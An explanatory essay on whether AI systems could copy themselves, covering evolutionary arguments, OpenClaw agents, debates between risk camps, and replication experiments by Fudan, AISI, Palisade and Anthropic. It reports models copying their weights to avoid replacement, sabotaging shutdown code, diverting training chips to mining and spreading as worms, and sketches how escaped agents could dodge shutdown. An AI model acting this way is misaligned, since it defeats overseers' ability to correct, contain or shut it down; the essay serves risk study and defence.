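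Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that breeding could go wrong anyway because developers can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour. Rare failures are easy to miss this way. If a system does something catastrophic once in a million uses, 100,000 test runs have about a 90 percent chance of missing it.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that breeders also judged dogs by their behaviour for thousands of years, without knowing any genetics. He adds that today's models gain nothing from deceiving people, because their future spread does not depend on it. This seems too strong, because developers keep and extend the models that do well in tests and with users, so a model that misleads its testers can have more successors. Boudry expects developers to select against any deception they find, but this would not remove the deception they miss.

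Breeding is the better description of AI development so far, and it gives people a chance to select for safety. It is least reassuring about traits that people cannot see or that they tolerate for profit. Boudry and Friederich also accept that AI systems that "go feral" by reproducing without human control could be gravely dangerous. The danger therefore depends largely on whether AI can copy itself without help. Müller and colleagues cite the tests in which models have done so as a sign that AI may soon reproduce without human control.

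### How fast, and in what direction

A population that can mutate and spread may still evolve slowly or die out. In Hintze's first experiment, about a quarter of the offspring were mutants, and none of those mutants could reproduce. If most mutations are harmful and defenders are removing copies, a lineage may die out before a useful mutation appears.

Hendrycks expects AI to evolve quickly because many generations could pass in minutes. At one generation a minute, a million would take less than two years. But a copy that has to find a server, get past its defences and earn money might need a day, so a million generations would take more than 2,700 years. Planned changes could make up for some of this delay, since an agent that finds a better way to hide can pass it on at once. They would also leave less to blind selection. Boudry and Friederich argue that an advanced AI system able to direct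 its own evolution would have little reason to submit to natural selection. It might copy itself exactly to keep its goals unchanged, though it would then adapt less easily to new defences.

The direction of change is just as uncertain. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents played a game of giving and the more successful half of each generation advised the next. Under the same rules, agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative over ten generations, while those running GPT-4o became less so. The experiment had no neutral condition, so part of the change may have come from the way each model wrote new strategies.

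Even a feral population would not necessarily cause extinction. Boudry points out that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and that decades of competition between computer viruses and antivirus software have not produced a catastrophe. He expects well-behaved AI to help hunt down feral AI. But unlike a parasite, which depends on its host, a replicator that did not need people could outlast them. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect an efficient AI replicator to eventually compete with people for resources, and that competition could do great harm even if the replicator were not hostile.

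### Agents that copy only their personality

Early in 2026, a popular open-source program called OpenClaw gave selection a more plausible starting point. OpenClaw lets a language model work as a long-running agent with its own memory and personality. Agents differ from one another in a few text files, which total about 50 kilobytes. Anyone can download the rest of the software, and the agent can use a language model that runs on a company's computers.

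*Personality Self-Replicators* (eggsyntax, 2026) explains the risk. To reproduce, an agent has to rent or borrow a server, install OpenClaw, upload its files and start the program. If its owner has left it with the password to a hosting account, it could do all this overnight. The new agent has the same personality and instructions as the old one, though neither has copied the model.

This takes much less ability than copying a model's weights. A large model's weights might fill a terabyte, which would take more than nine days to send over a slow home connection of 10 megabits a second. The 50 kilobytes would take 0.04 seconds. A copy of the weights also needs expensive chips, while the agent needs only an ordinary server, which some companies provide free. The agent must still pay for the hosted model, perhaps with money from odd jobs, donations or fraud.

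Relying on a hosted model also makes these agents easier to shut off. The company that runs the model can refuse their requests, which would stop every agent using it, wherever their files were. Hosting companies can close the servers, banks can block payments, and security researchers can exploit flaws in the agent software. An agent could get around some of these measures by switching to another company's model or an open-weight one, so the defence will weaken as more models become good enough to run such agents.

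The files are well suited to selection. An agent changes them whenever it adds to its memory, its copies inherit the changes, and a small edit is less likely to be fatal than a mistake in computer code. Changes to such text can have large effects. In an experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, the same model's accuracy ranged from 10 to 94 percent depending on its instructions. But the gains from better instructions are limited if the model itself is not very capable. Selection would probably make the agents more persistent well before it made them much more powerful.

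eggsyntax considers them unlikely to threaten human survival and compares them to computer viruses. Such a threat can still be stubborn. In 2021, police forces from eight countries seized the servers behind the malware Emotet, and within a year it was spreading again. *Personality Self-Replicators* recommends that hosting companies and model providers plan how to detect these agents now, because an early outbreak would be easier to stop than one that had already adapted to people's defences.

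Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want central and complete human control over the reproduction of AI systems. They invoke the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying precautions when the possible damage is serious or irreversible. Boudry distrusts that principle because people have used it to block beneficial technologies such as nuclear power, but he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators first need a measurable way to tell when a system has become able to evolve. They recommend assessing both the model and the whole system around it. This would be essential for an OpenClaw agent, because the part that varies and spreads is a set of text files that a test of the model would not cover.

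## The views that copying is not what decides the matter

Much of the danger from grey goo, human-level AI and selection comes from copying. Some critics think copying gets too much attention, but they agree on little else. Some expect AI to be deadly because of its intelligence, or because of the power people have already given it. Others doubt that AI will cause extinction at all.

Their objections are easier to judge if three claims stay separate:

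- Copying is sufficient: a technology that can copy itself would cause a catastrophe without any other remarkable ability.
- Copying is necessary: the technology could not cause a catastrophe unless it copied itself.
- Copying is aggravating: something else causes the harm, but copying makes it harder to reverse.

An argument against one of these claims may not refute the other two. Copying is not sufficient to make something an existential risk, since soil bacteria copy themselves everywhere and do no harm. An asteroid could end humanity without copying itself, so copying is not necessary for every existential risk, though it might be for a particular technology. We can't tell from either example whether a rogue AI would be harder to stop if it had copies in a hundred data centres.

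Hardly anyone thinks the ability to copy itself is enough to make a technology an existential risk. Karnofsky thinks copying would be enough for AI systems that already have human-level ability and want to defeat people. Grey goo would have to digest living things as well as multiply.

### Replicators as a superintelligence's tools

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) makes the best-known case that intelligence is the most important factor. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares is its president. They argue that sufficiently intelligent AI will develop its own goals, which will conflict with human ones, and that a superintelligence would easily win the conflict. They conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die.

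Copying comes up only as one of the things a superintelligence could do with its abilities, not as a step in this argument. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to the book, describes microscopic factories that live on sunlight and air and double in number every hour. The factories could spread until almost everyone had breathed one in, then release a poison at a set time. They could also kill people incidentally, by using up the planet's resources for some other project.

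These machines could be as mindless as Drexler's, since only their design would require intelligence. Drexler came to doubt that anyone would have a reason to build a runaway replicator, but a superintelligence in conflict with humanity might have one.

Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest why nature has never produced such a machine. Evolution reaches new designs through small changes, nearly all of which have to be useful immediately. A mutation that gives a 3 percent advantage usually dies out, and if it survives, it takes about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. An arm that places single atoms would be useless until it was complete, so evolution would probably never make one, but an engineer could. This explains why such a machine might be possible and still not exist in nature, but it does not show that the machine is possible, and the earlier doubts about grey goo's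 chemistry still apply.

They add that the book's argument does not depend on this technology. Its story of an AI takeover leaves out atom-by-atom manufacturing. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its own retelling explains that the book's AI, Sable, thinks as a single mind across hundreds of thousands of chips. The retelling turns Sable into many separate copies, which suggests that the plot works either way. But the book's story also includes a global pandemic, and germs are replicators, so one of the AI's weapons might have to copy itself even if the AI never does.

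Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to have plenty of copies without having to make them itself. In *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?* they argue that the hard part is getting a computer to do something at all, and that doing it on a huge scale soon follows. They estimate that about 200,000 instances of GPT-5 were running at any time in August 2025. OpenAI started those copies because customers wanted them, and the model did not have to escape or steal anything.

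If these views are right, a ban on unauthorised self-copying would miss the main danger. The Beijing red line allows a system to copy itself if people approve and help, and a company that wants more copies will do both.

Karnofsky replies that human-level systems would be enough if there were very many of them. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that copies would be scarce for long. They expect that a million copies would be running soon after AI became capable enough to take over with that many. On that view, more copies could make the danger arrive a little sooner but would not create it.

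It is less clear that intelligence would settle the conflict. According to a review in Lawfare, the book leaves open whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* (2024) notes that elephants are far more intelligent than beetles but do not seem to dominate them. Beetles are small, numerous and quick to breed, so the example also suggests that reproduction can make up for a lack of intelligence, at least for survival.

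What an AI can do also depends on its surroundings. In *Set Sail For Fail?* (2022), an essay on the blog Nintil, José Luis Ricón points out that an AI in a small data centre in the middle of the Amazon jungle could do nothing of interest. An AI in seventeenth-century London would also be severely limited. Modern society is more exposed because anyone can rent computers almost anonymously and people do so much of their business online. A superintelligence would probably find more ways to use its surroundings than a person could, but it would still depend on what was available there.

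### Obedient AI and dangerous recipes

The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the danger would remain even if AI always did as it was told, because the basic problem is the power that superintelligence would give to whoever used it. It could help people discover what he calls "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple technologies capable of killing nearly everyone. Someone who wanted to end the world could ask an AI for help. Developers can train a model to refuse, but others can remove that training or build a model without it.

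Nielsen's example of such a person is a member of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them trained scientists, and some of its leaders were trying to bring about an apocalypse. It killed dozens of people at most, because its weapons worked poorly. Nielsen fears that AI would supply the competence the cult lacked.

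The AI in this scenario never copies itself, so it does not need that ability. But two of the three recipes Nielsen discusses are for replicators, an engineered virus and mirror bacteria. The third is for an easily made nuclear weapon, which he does not think would be an existential risk by itself, though it might set off a larger war. A small group cannot make enough bombs or poison to reach everyone, but a replicator does most of its own manufacturing and distribution. A self-copying weapon may therefore be close to necessary for attackers with few resources, while a superintelligence that controlled factories would have more options.

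### Power that people have already handed over

People could also give AI control. AI Impacts compares humanity's position to Henry VI of England's when he became king as a baby. A child monarch may have all the official power but cannot use it well, because the advisers understand so much more. If AI becomes much better than people at making decisions, people may leave most decisions to it and lose control of the future without any AI escaping or rebelling. None of the ten arguments on the AI Impacts list has self-copying as a premise.

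An AI that did try to act against people might also do better by staying where it was deployed than by escaping. Escaped copies would have to earn money to rent chips while hiding from the police, whereas a company pays for its own model's chips, guards the building and gives the model work to do. A model inside an army might help choose targets. One inside a laboratory might help design experiments, and one inside an AI company might write software for training its successor. Escaped copies would have to break in to get this access, and would come under suspicion as soon as anyone noticed them.

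METR decided to give rogue replication a lower priority than other dangers, which is consistent with this view. Testing whether a model can rent a server and copy its files there would not show whether it could misuse a position of trust.

Staying put is risky for the AI, however, because the company can read its messages, limit its access and switch it off, and may replace it within months. An AI that expected people to retrain or delete it would have a reason to leave while it could, even if operating elsewhere was harder. It might also keep its position and hide a copy elsewhere as insurance. Its power would then not come from copying, but the copy would make it harder to remove after someone discovered what it was doing.

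Soares also treats copying as a result of other kinds of power. The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) describes his view of how AI systems might move from taking internet access to taking energy and computing power. In the worst case, they would escape or replicate by enlisting people who trusted them. "We're not there yet," Soares said, "but that's the trajectory we're on."

### Why capability might not become power

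The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject much of this view. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in charge. They accept that AI's capabilities may keep increasing indefinitely, but they distinguish capability from power, by which they mean the ability to change one's environment.

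Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI could escape human control only if greater capability first gave AI systems more power and the systems then used that power against people. Yudkowsky and Soares think people will be unable to prevent the first step once AI is clever enough, but Narayanan and Kapoor think it is the step people can best control, because people decide what AI has access to. Kapoor made the same point in a discussion for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, saying that even a capable system needs human and institutional choices before it has power in the real world.

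They also expect those choices to take time. Electric motors did little for factories' productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because owners had to redesign the factories around them. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. One widely used hospital program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice.

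On this view, an AI has to prove trustworthy in minor tasks before anyone gives it important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it breaks traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owners will switch it off long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory. A more deceptive system might behave well until it had power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem that AI can help solve by detecting deception in other systems.

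They say little about copying, and treat an AI agent that "escapes" and copies itself as one case of an AI acting against its users' intentions. They think the main defence should be in the places where such an agent would do harm, so banks, power companies and software makers should strengthen their systems against all attackers. These organisations can also use AI to find weaknesses before attackers do. Google, for example, has added language models to the tools it uses to test open-source software for faults.

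A serious objection to the claim that copying is sufficient is that a million copies of a program do not control a power station unless someone gives them access or they break in. Karnofsky compares the number of copies with the size of armies or the workforce, but this leaves out the weapons and orders that soldiers already have. New copies of an AI model have only a computer.

The argument about slow adoption is weaker against a rogue AI. A hospital can take years to approve a new program, but an AI that can steal money and computing power can turn its capability into power without anyone choosing to adopt it. Slow adoption limits how much power people hand over, so it is a better answer to the story of the child king than to that of the escaped agent. If an agent escapes, the outcome depends on whether defenders with AI can stay ahead of it.

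Testing before deployment has limits too, since a capable model can do harm during the test. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models escaped internal testing and hacked companies in the summer of 2026. This shows that a model can do harm before customers trust it, but it is not evidence of a takeover, because the companies still controlled the models.

Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that military AI is a concern, but they leave it out of their analysis because so much of it is secret and governments have different incentives. This gap is large because an army gives its systems access to weapons and may accept less testing if it fears that an enemy is moving faster.

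Much of their disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is about whether AI can be vastly better than people at the things that bring power. They doubt that the word "superintelligence" has a useful meaning, because people can use AI to increase their own abilities. They predict that AI will not greatly outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, a superintelligence could not gain power through persuasion or reliably plan around what everyone else would do. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, agrees that they make good points about tests and slow adoption but argues that their essay understates how much change AI will bring.

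Kapoor has also argued that current AI systems are not on course for general intelligence. That argument looks less convincing given what models can do at the end of 2026. But neither the distinction between capability and power nor the advice to strengthen defences depends on that argument.

The two camps give nearly opposite advice. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose efforts to keep powerful AI in a few hands, including bans on open-weight models, because the knowledge is already widespread and relying on a few models would leave everyone with the same weaknesses. Segerie and Gédéon, who feared rogue replication, wanted a non-proliferation treaty. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that if they are wrong about the future, promoting open models could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend going ahead cautiously and being ready to change course, but that would be difficult because nobody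 can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it.

### Ricón's complaint about nanotechnology

Ricón takes the risk from AI seriously but criticizes the usual accounts of how it would defeat humanity. Many of those he found relied on self-replicating nanotechnology, a rapid cycle of self-improvement or a superhuman power to manipulate people. In one scenario he quotes from Yudkowsky, an AI emails DNA sequences to a laboratory, persuades someone to mix the resulting proteins, and ends up with diamond-like bacteria that spread through the atmosphere. Ricón found such stories hard to assess because they might run into physical limits that their authors had not examined.

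Ricón thinks people's training affects how they react. In mathematics or computer science, something that no rule forbids can often be made to work, so people from those fields may assume that a clever enough AI would find a way. Engineers are used to designs that break no known law and still fail. Ricón sides with the engineers, since the laws of physics may rule out more than anyone can prove from first principles. He admits that he had not read Drexler's books, so his complaint is a reason to ask for better evidence but doesn't show that the machines are impossible.

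He removed all three abilities to see what would be left. He imagined the whole staff of Google thinking a hundred times faster than normal, with excellent memories and the ability to share thoughts directly. He concluded that an AI with these advantages could threaten humanity, given enough time, even if it had no new physics and could manipulate people no better than the best human con artist.

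The complaint therefore counts against particular routes to extinction, not against the danger of AI in general. It weakens the claim that mindless replicators would be sufficient, because they have no other route. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that their book's scenario does not depend on nanotechnology. But they also think a superintelligence would most likely find some technology at least as powerful, so their confidence still rests partly on machines that nobody has built. Without such machines, Ricón argues, an AI would need either human helpers or many general-purpose robots. Both would take time and give people more chances to notice.

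Ricón also disputes Karnofsky's estimate of how many copies there would be. Karnofsky counts arithmetic operations, but chips also have to hold the model's weights in memory. Ricón uses GPT-3 as an example, a language model from 2020 whose weights fill about 350 gigabytes. He assumes that OpenAI trained it on 1,024 chips with 32 gigabytes of memory each. Those chips could perform enough operations to run about 100,000 copies, but their memory could hold only about 90 sets of weights.

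Ninety is too low for the number of agents, because chips can run many conversations through one set of weights at the same time. Each conversation needs some memory of its own, so memory still sets a limit, but a higher one. Sharing chips also makes the agents easier to stop, since shutting down one set would stop every agent that ran on it.

Ricón doesn't think the number of copies matters much, because a single fast system could be dangerous enough. His imaginary Google does an enormous amount of work through speed, while Karnofsky imagines many copies doing it, so they differ less about how much AI labour would be dangerous than about how to count it. They differ more clearly about how easily people could stop such an AI. Ricón expected the core of a powerful AI to need a large data centre, which would give defenders a target. Some of his reviewers thought AI could spread its work across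 several places or shrink the model, and he accepted that he might be wrong.

### What computer viruses count against

As Boudry pointed out, decades of computer viruses have not led to a catastrophe. This is strong evidence that copying is not sufficient to cause one, even when the copies find new computers by themselves and at first spread faster than anyone can respond.

People who worry about replication risk can reasonably reply that these programs could do very little besides copy themselves. A worm that relies on one fault in Windows is useless against a computer whose owner has fixed the fault. It cannot look for another, as an AI agent might. The history of viruses is therefore a better guide to an agent that copies itself without learning much than to one that changes its methods as defenders respond.

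Yudkowsky and Soares could accept this history and argue that self-copying programs may have done nothing worse than expensive damage in decades because they lacked intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor could say that defenders limited the damage and will now have AI as well. The record fits both explanations, because it contains no case of a highly capable program that copied itself against people's wishes for years.

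### Where copying may still be necessary

An AI inside a company or army might do catastrophic harm without copying itself. But an AI that could kill everyone could not necessarily manage without people, because chips, power stations and robots wear out. Ajeya Cotra, in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, describes self-sufficient AI as systems that control mines, factories and robots and can keep growing their own population without human labour. To outlast humanity, an AI would need at least enough of this ability to replace what broke.

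Replication might be necessary in the sense of making hardware, not just copying files. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI could rely on human infrastructure until it had built its own. An AI that did not care about its own future would not need to wait until then. Ricón imagines a system whose goal is to make Earth uninhabitable. It could succeed even if it stopped working the next day.

### Copying as a way to make harm harder to reverse

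Most of these objections do not refute the claim that copying makes the danger worse. Suppose the authorities have a 90 percent chance of shutting down a rogue AI at any one site. If it runs at ten sites and each attempt succeeds or fails independently, their chance of shutting it down at all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. With fifty sites, the chance is about 0.5 percent. Any surviving copy might then make more copies.

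The calculation is too pessimistic if the copies are so alike that one method of removing them works on every copy. In the extreme case, fifty sites would be no harder to clear than one. Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about relying on a single model applies to rogue copies too.

They also recommend designing AI systems so that people can reverse the systems' actions. If an agent sends a copy of itself to an unknown computer, its owners may be unable to undo it, which is a reason to control copying more strictly than most other actions. This reason applies even if the copy would never threaten humanity.

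Copying would add much less to the danger from the superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, because if people would lose to a single system anyway, more copies cannot make the loss much worse. Copying matters most when an AI is too capable to ignore but people could still stop it if they found every copy. Researchers have done little to prepare for that case. Gruetzemacher (2026) notes that they have worked extensively on preventing loss of control but very little on what to do after an AI starts operating outside human control. He proposes plans for containing and disabling such a system, and for making infrastructure sturdy enough to limit the damage in the meantime.

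## Can AI systems copy themselves without help?

The first of the five conditions is that the replicator copies itself without help. Researchers have tested AI systems for this since at least 2023, but people disagree about whether the results show that any system has done it.

People disagree partly because they use "copying itself" to mean different things. It can mean duplicating a file, which any computer can do, or finding another machine, getting a working model onto it and starting again from there. The ability to copy itself is also different from the tendency to do so. A system that copies itself when told to might never do so otherwise.

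### From copying a file to spreading

To spread, an AI system has to find another computer and get permission to run programs on it. It then has to transfer its weights there, or download them again, and set up the software that runs the model. Finally, the new copy has to keep running long enough to do all of this again.

The chance of completing the chain is the product of the chances at each step. The newsletter Import AI describes an experiment in which an agent found a weakness in its target about 80 percent of the time, exploited it in about 53 percent of those cases, and copied itself in 88 percent of the cases where the exploit worked. The whole attack therefore succeeded about 37 percent of the time, even though the researchers had supplied ready-made tools for the copying step.

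At that rate, three generations in a row would succeed at the first attempt only about 5 percent of the time. But if each copy made three attempts, R would be about 1.1 and the population would grow.

### Early tests

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two open-weight models, the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and the 72-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, could replicate themselves. The researchers connected each model to software that let it run commands on a computer, then told it to copy itself. A trial counted as a success if the model started a copy that had the same abilities, ran separately from the original and stayed running. Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine.

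Critics replied that the task was easy. The models had copied and started files, checked for errors and written a few simple scripts, all on a computer the researchers had provided with the weights, the chips and most of the software already in place. Ten trials per model also give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Still, the critics accepted that the ability was real, and saw no reason why stronger models could not copy themselves despite deliberate obstacles.

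In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), the same team tested 32 AI systems and found that 11 could copy themselves without human help. One of the 11 had only 14 billion weights and could run on a personal computer.

In April 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a collection of 86 tasks in 20 groups. The tasks cover four abilities needed for self-replication: obtaining resources, getting model weights out of a developer's systems, setting up copies on new computers, and keeping those copies running for long periods. They tested five leading models and concluded that none was yet a credible threat, though the models succeeded at many of the component tasks and were improving rapidly.

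Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed best of the five models. It had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and in nine groups when only the hardest tasks were counted. The models could rent servers and copy weights past simple security measures, but they had trouble passing the identity checks that some companies require and setting up copies that would last.

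Ten attempts is a generous allowance, because an agent that succeeds only 7 percent of the time has a 52 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A model could therefore reach this level while failing almost every attempt. Those failures would hardly matter if the agent were guessing its way through a task on its own computer, but they would be a serious problem if the first one alerted a bank or a security team.

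RepliBench also tested the skills needed for replication separately, so a good score did not show that a model could combine them. The models' weakness at persistence was the more reassuring result, because a model that can start copies but can't keep them running has an R that soon falls below 1.

### Whether a model would try

The Fudan researchers told their models to replicate, so their results don't show whether a model would do it unasked. According to an essay in Quanta Magazine (2026), people fear a machine that wants something more than one that knows a lot. Its example is a story Geoffrey Hinton told at the Royal Institution in London in July 2025. In the story, researchers told a chatbot that they were going to replace it with a different version on another server, then discovered that it had copied itself onto that server.

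The story closely resembles an experiment that Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, published in December 2024. The researchers gave several models a goal and let them find notes describing their developers' plan to replace them. They also gave the models access to what looked like a file of their own weights. Some models tried to copy that file over the replacement. OpenAI reported that its model o1 did so in about 2 percent of runs. The server and the weights were fake, so no model copied itself.

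Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* mentions this result alongside experiments by Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, in which some models sabotaged code meant to shut them down. Such tests are evidence that a model can act to preserve itself as a means to an end. They are weak evidence about how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the situation to encourage it. Even so, 2 percent is a high rate for a model with millions of users, if some of them create the same situation by accident.

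Copying can also start as part of a legitimate job. In 2025, researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory gave agents realistic work that could sensibly involve starting extra copies, such as keeping an online service running as demand rose and fell. They counted how often the agents made more copies than the work required. More than half of the 21 models showed what the researchers considered a pronounced tendency to replicate out of control when the work put pressure on them. In February 2026, the laboratory tested self-replication again in a scenario where computing resources were scarce.

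The agents could make unwanted copies just by misjudging how much copying their task called for, which is a more plausible cause than a fear of death. But the extra copies ran on computers the agents already had permission to use, where an ordinary limit on the number of copies would have prevented them.

Around the beginning of 2026, Alibaba researchers reported that they had discovered by accident that an agent they were training had diverted some of the training chips to mining cryptocurrency, though nobody had asked it to. The agent did not copy itself, but a replicator would need money and computing power.

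A model also doesn't need to be inclined to copy itself if a person tells it to, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do that. Criminals have released self-copying programs for decades. Tests of whether a model can copy itself are therefore enough to judge the danger from criminals, but judging the danger from an AI system that escapes on its own also requires knowing how often it would try.

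### Breaking into test machines

Palisade Research tested more of the replication process in May 2026 for *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. It set up computers with known security weaknesses and told AI agents to copy themselves onto those computers. An agent had to break in, install a model and start it with a copy of the agent's own instructions and software. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, succeeded in 81 percent of attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33 percent.

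Neither of these models copied itself in the full sense, because the agents had no access to their own weights, which are on their developers' servers. They installed an open-weight Qwen model instead. That model is less capable than Opus 4.6, and producing the next generation would depend on its abilities.

Palisade also tested whether Qwen models could install their own weights, which is a better test of a replicator. Qwen3.6, with 27 billion weights, succeeded in 33 percent of attempts while running on a single chip. The older Qwen3.5 is more than four times as large but succeeded in only 6 to 19 percent. The successful copies could attack another machine and make further copies.

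At a success rate of 33 percent, each copy needs to attack more than three suitable machines on average to keep R above 1, and at 6 percent it needs to attack about 17. Finding that many may be easy on a network full of badly maintained computers, but each failed attack gives someone a chance to notice.

The website Live in the Future lists other ways in which the test was easy. Each target ran faulty software that a competent administrator would have repaired, and had chips that could run the model. Nobody had to approve the agents' commands. Outside a laboratory, an agent would first have to find machines that were both vulnerable and powerful enough to run the model, and these are much rarer than vulnerable machines.

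An experiment from June 2026 came closer to real conditions. Researchers built an AI worm, a program that uses an AI model to decide how to spread from computer to computer. Unlike ordinary worms, which use a fixed method of attack, it could choose a different approach for each machine.

The researchers released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on a test network of 33 machines. The network included Linux and Windows computers and small internet-connected devices, and it had security problems common in companies. The worm reached an average of 20.4 machines, or about 62 percent of the network. In some runs, it produced copies of copies up to seven generations deep.

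The worm went from one machine to about 20 in a week, which is a little over four doublings, or one about every 39 hours on average. The worm probably spread faster at first and slowed as it ran out of easy targets.

The worm ran open-weight models on the machines it had taken over, so the attacker paid nothing for each new infection. Unlike an OpenClaw agent that uses a hosted model, the worm also didn't depend on an AI company that could refuse its requests. Machines too weak to run a model could still help the worm reach other machines.

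Of these experiments, this one is the best evidence that an AI system can keep a chain of copies going. Seven generations would be very unlikely if each copy were much worse at spreading than the one before. But people wrote the worm, released it, and chose the network's weaknesses. The experiment shows that someone could build such a weapon, but it provides little evidence about whether a model would turn itself into one.

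### Fifteen television boxes

These programs still needed some computers with powerful chips. According to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026), the largest commercial models may have more than 5 trillion weights and can run only in data centres, where their developers can watch them and shut them down. A model with a few billion weights can run almost anywhere.

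In October 2026, Anthropic published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a study of whether small models could spread across cheap household devices such as smart ovens. Zhou and Freeman work in Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests AI models for risky behaviour. They wrote that such spread might be only months away, based on three experiments, each on a different part of the problem.

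The first was about getting a model to run on unfamiliar hardware. This often fails because each kind of device needs its own combination of software, and one wrong version can stop the model from running. According to a Chinese report on the study, 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), the researchers had Qwen3.5, with 9 billion weights, install Llama 3.1, with 8 billion. They tried nine types of hardware, including small circuit boards, Macs and a computer with a high-end gaming chip, and Qwen got Llama running on eight of them.

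The success rate was 45 percent for the first of six generations and ranged from 61 to 84 percent for the later ones. When an attempt failed, the researchers started a fresh instance of Qwen and gave it the notes that earlier instances had written about what went wrong. The model's weights never changed, so all of the improvement came from the notes. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had predicted in April that AI systems could inherit what their parents had learned in this way.

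Zhou and Freeman also let the small model, Qwen, query a much stronger one, Claude Opus 4.8, for advice. This did not help, because Qwen diagnosed its problems too poorly to produce useful questions.

The second experiment tested whether cheap devices have enough computing power. Zhou and Freeman bought 15 off-brand Android television boxes for about $55 each. Each box had 4 gigabytes of memory, too little for Google's Gemma 4, which has 26 billion weights, so they split the model across the boxes. Together the boxes ran it at 0.39 tokens a second.

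At that speed, a reply of 1,000 tokens would take about 43 minutes, and the boxes could produce fewer than 34,000 tokens a day. An agent may need that many to install software on a single device if it runs into errors. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, Zhou and Freeman expect each copy to take a day or more. They put the doubling time at several days, which would leave defenders far more time than grey goo would.

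The researchers set up the boxes by hand, so no model had to install anything or find another box. This experiment therefore shows only that the hardware is good enough.

When people say that an AI model replicated itself, most mean the third experiment. Zhou and Freeman built an isolated network of eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices, and placed a worm on one of them. A model had to find the other seven, transfer the files, get a language model working on each and start the next generation of the worm. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. It was the only open-weight model tested that completed the whole cycle. Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when doing them in sequence.

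Two features made this much easier than it would be in practice. The devices required no login, so GLM-5.2 did not have to break into them. Zhou and Freeman say the result is therefore an upper bound on what would happen in practice. GLM-5.2 was also too large to run on the devices. According to 华尔街见闻, it worked from a separate server throughout and installed the small Llama model on them.

Switching off that server would have stopped the worm. Zhou and Freeman warn that a real replicator would be hard to shut down because, unlike their test worm, it would have no central point to switch off.

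The table compares the tests by which model did the work and which one ended up on the new machine.

| Test | Model that did the work | Model it installed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan University, 2024 | Qwen2.5 (72 billion weights) | Itself, on the same computer | 9 of 10 trials |
| *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* | Opus 4.6 | A Qwen model | 81% of attempts |
| *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* | Qwen3.6 (27 billion weights) | Itself | 33% of attempts |
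| Zhou and Freeman | GLM-5.2 | Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) | All 8 machines in 4 of 5 trials |

The model with the highest success rate at replication on another machine did not itself have to fit on that machine. A true replicator has to be small enough to run on the machines available to it and capable enough to repeat the whole process. Qwen3.6 came closest to this, but it ran on a data-centre chip.

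### The forecast for small models

Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that if small models keep improving at their historical rate, one with 30 billion weights or fewer will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. They say only that small replicators "may be possible soon after".

The forecast is plausible as a claim about model capabilities. Small models have repeatedly caught up with larger ones from a year or so earlier, and in Palisade's tests a newer Qwen model beat an older one more than four times its size. The forecast is less convincing about spreading in the real world, because GLM-5.2 was tested without logins. A small model that matched its result would also have to work at the speed of the television boxes and keep going when someone unplugged one of them.

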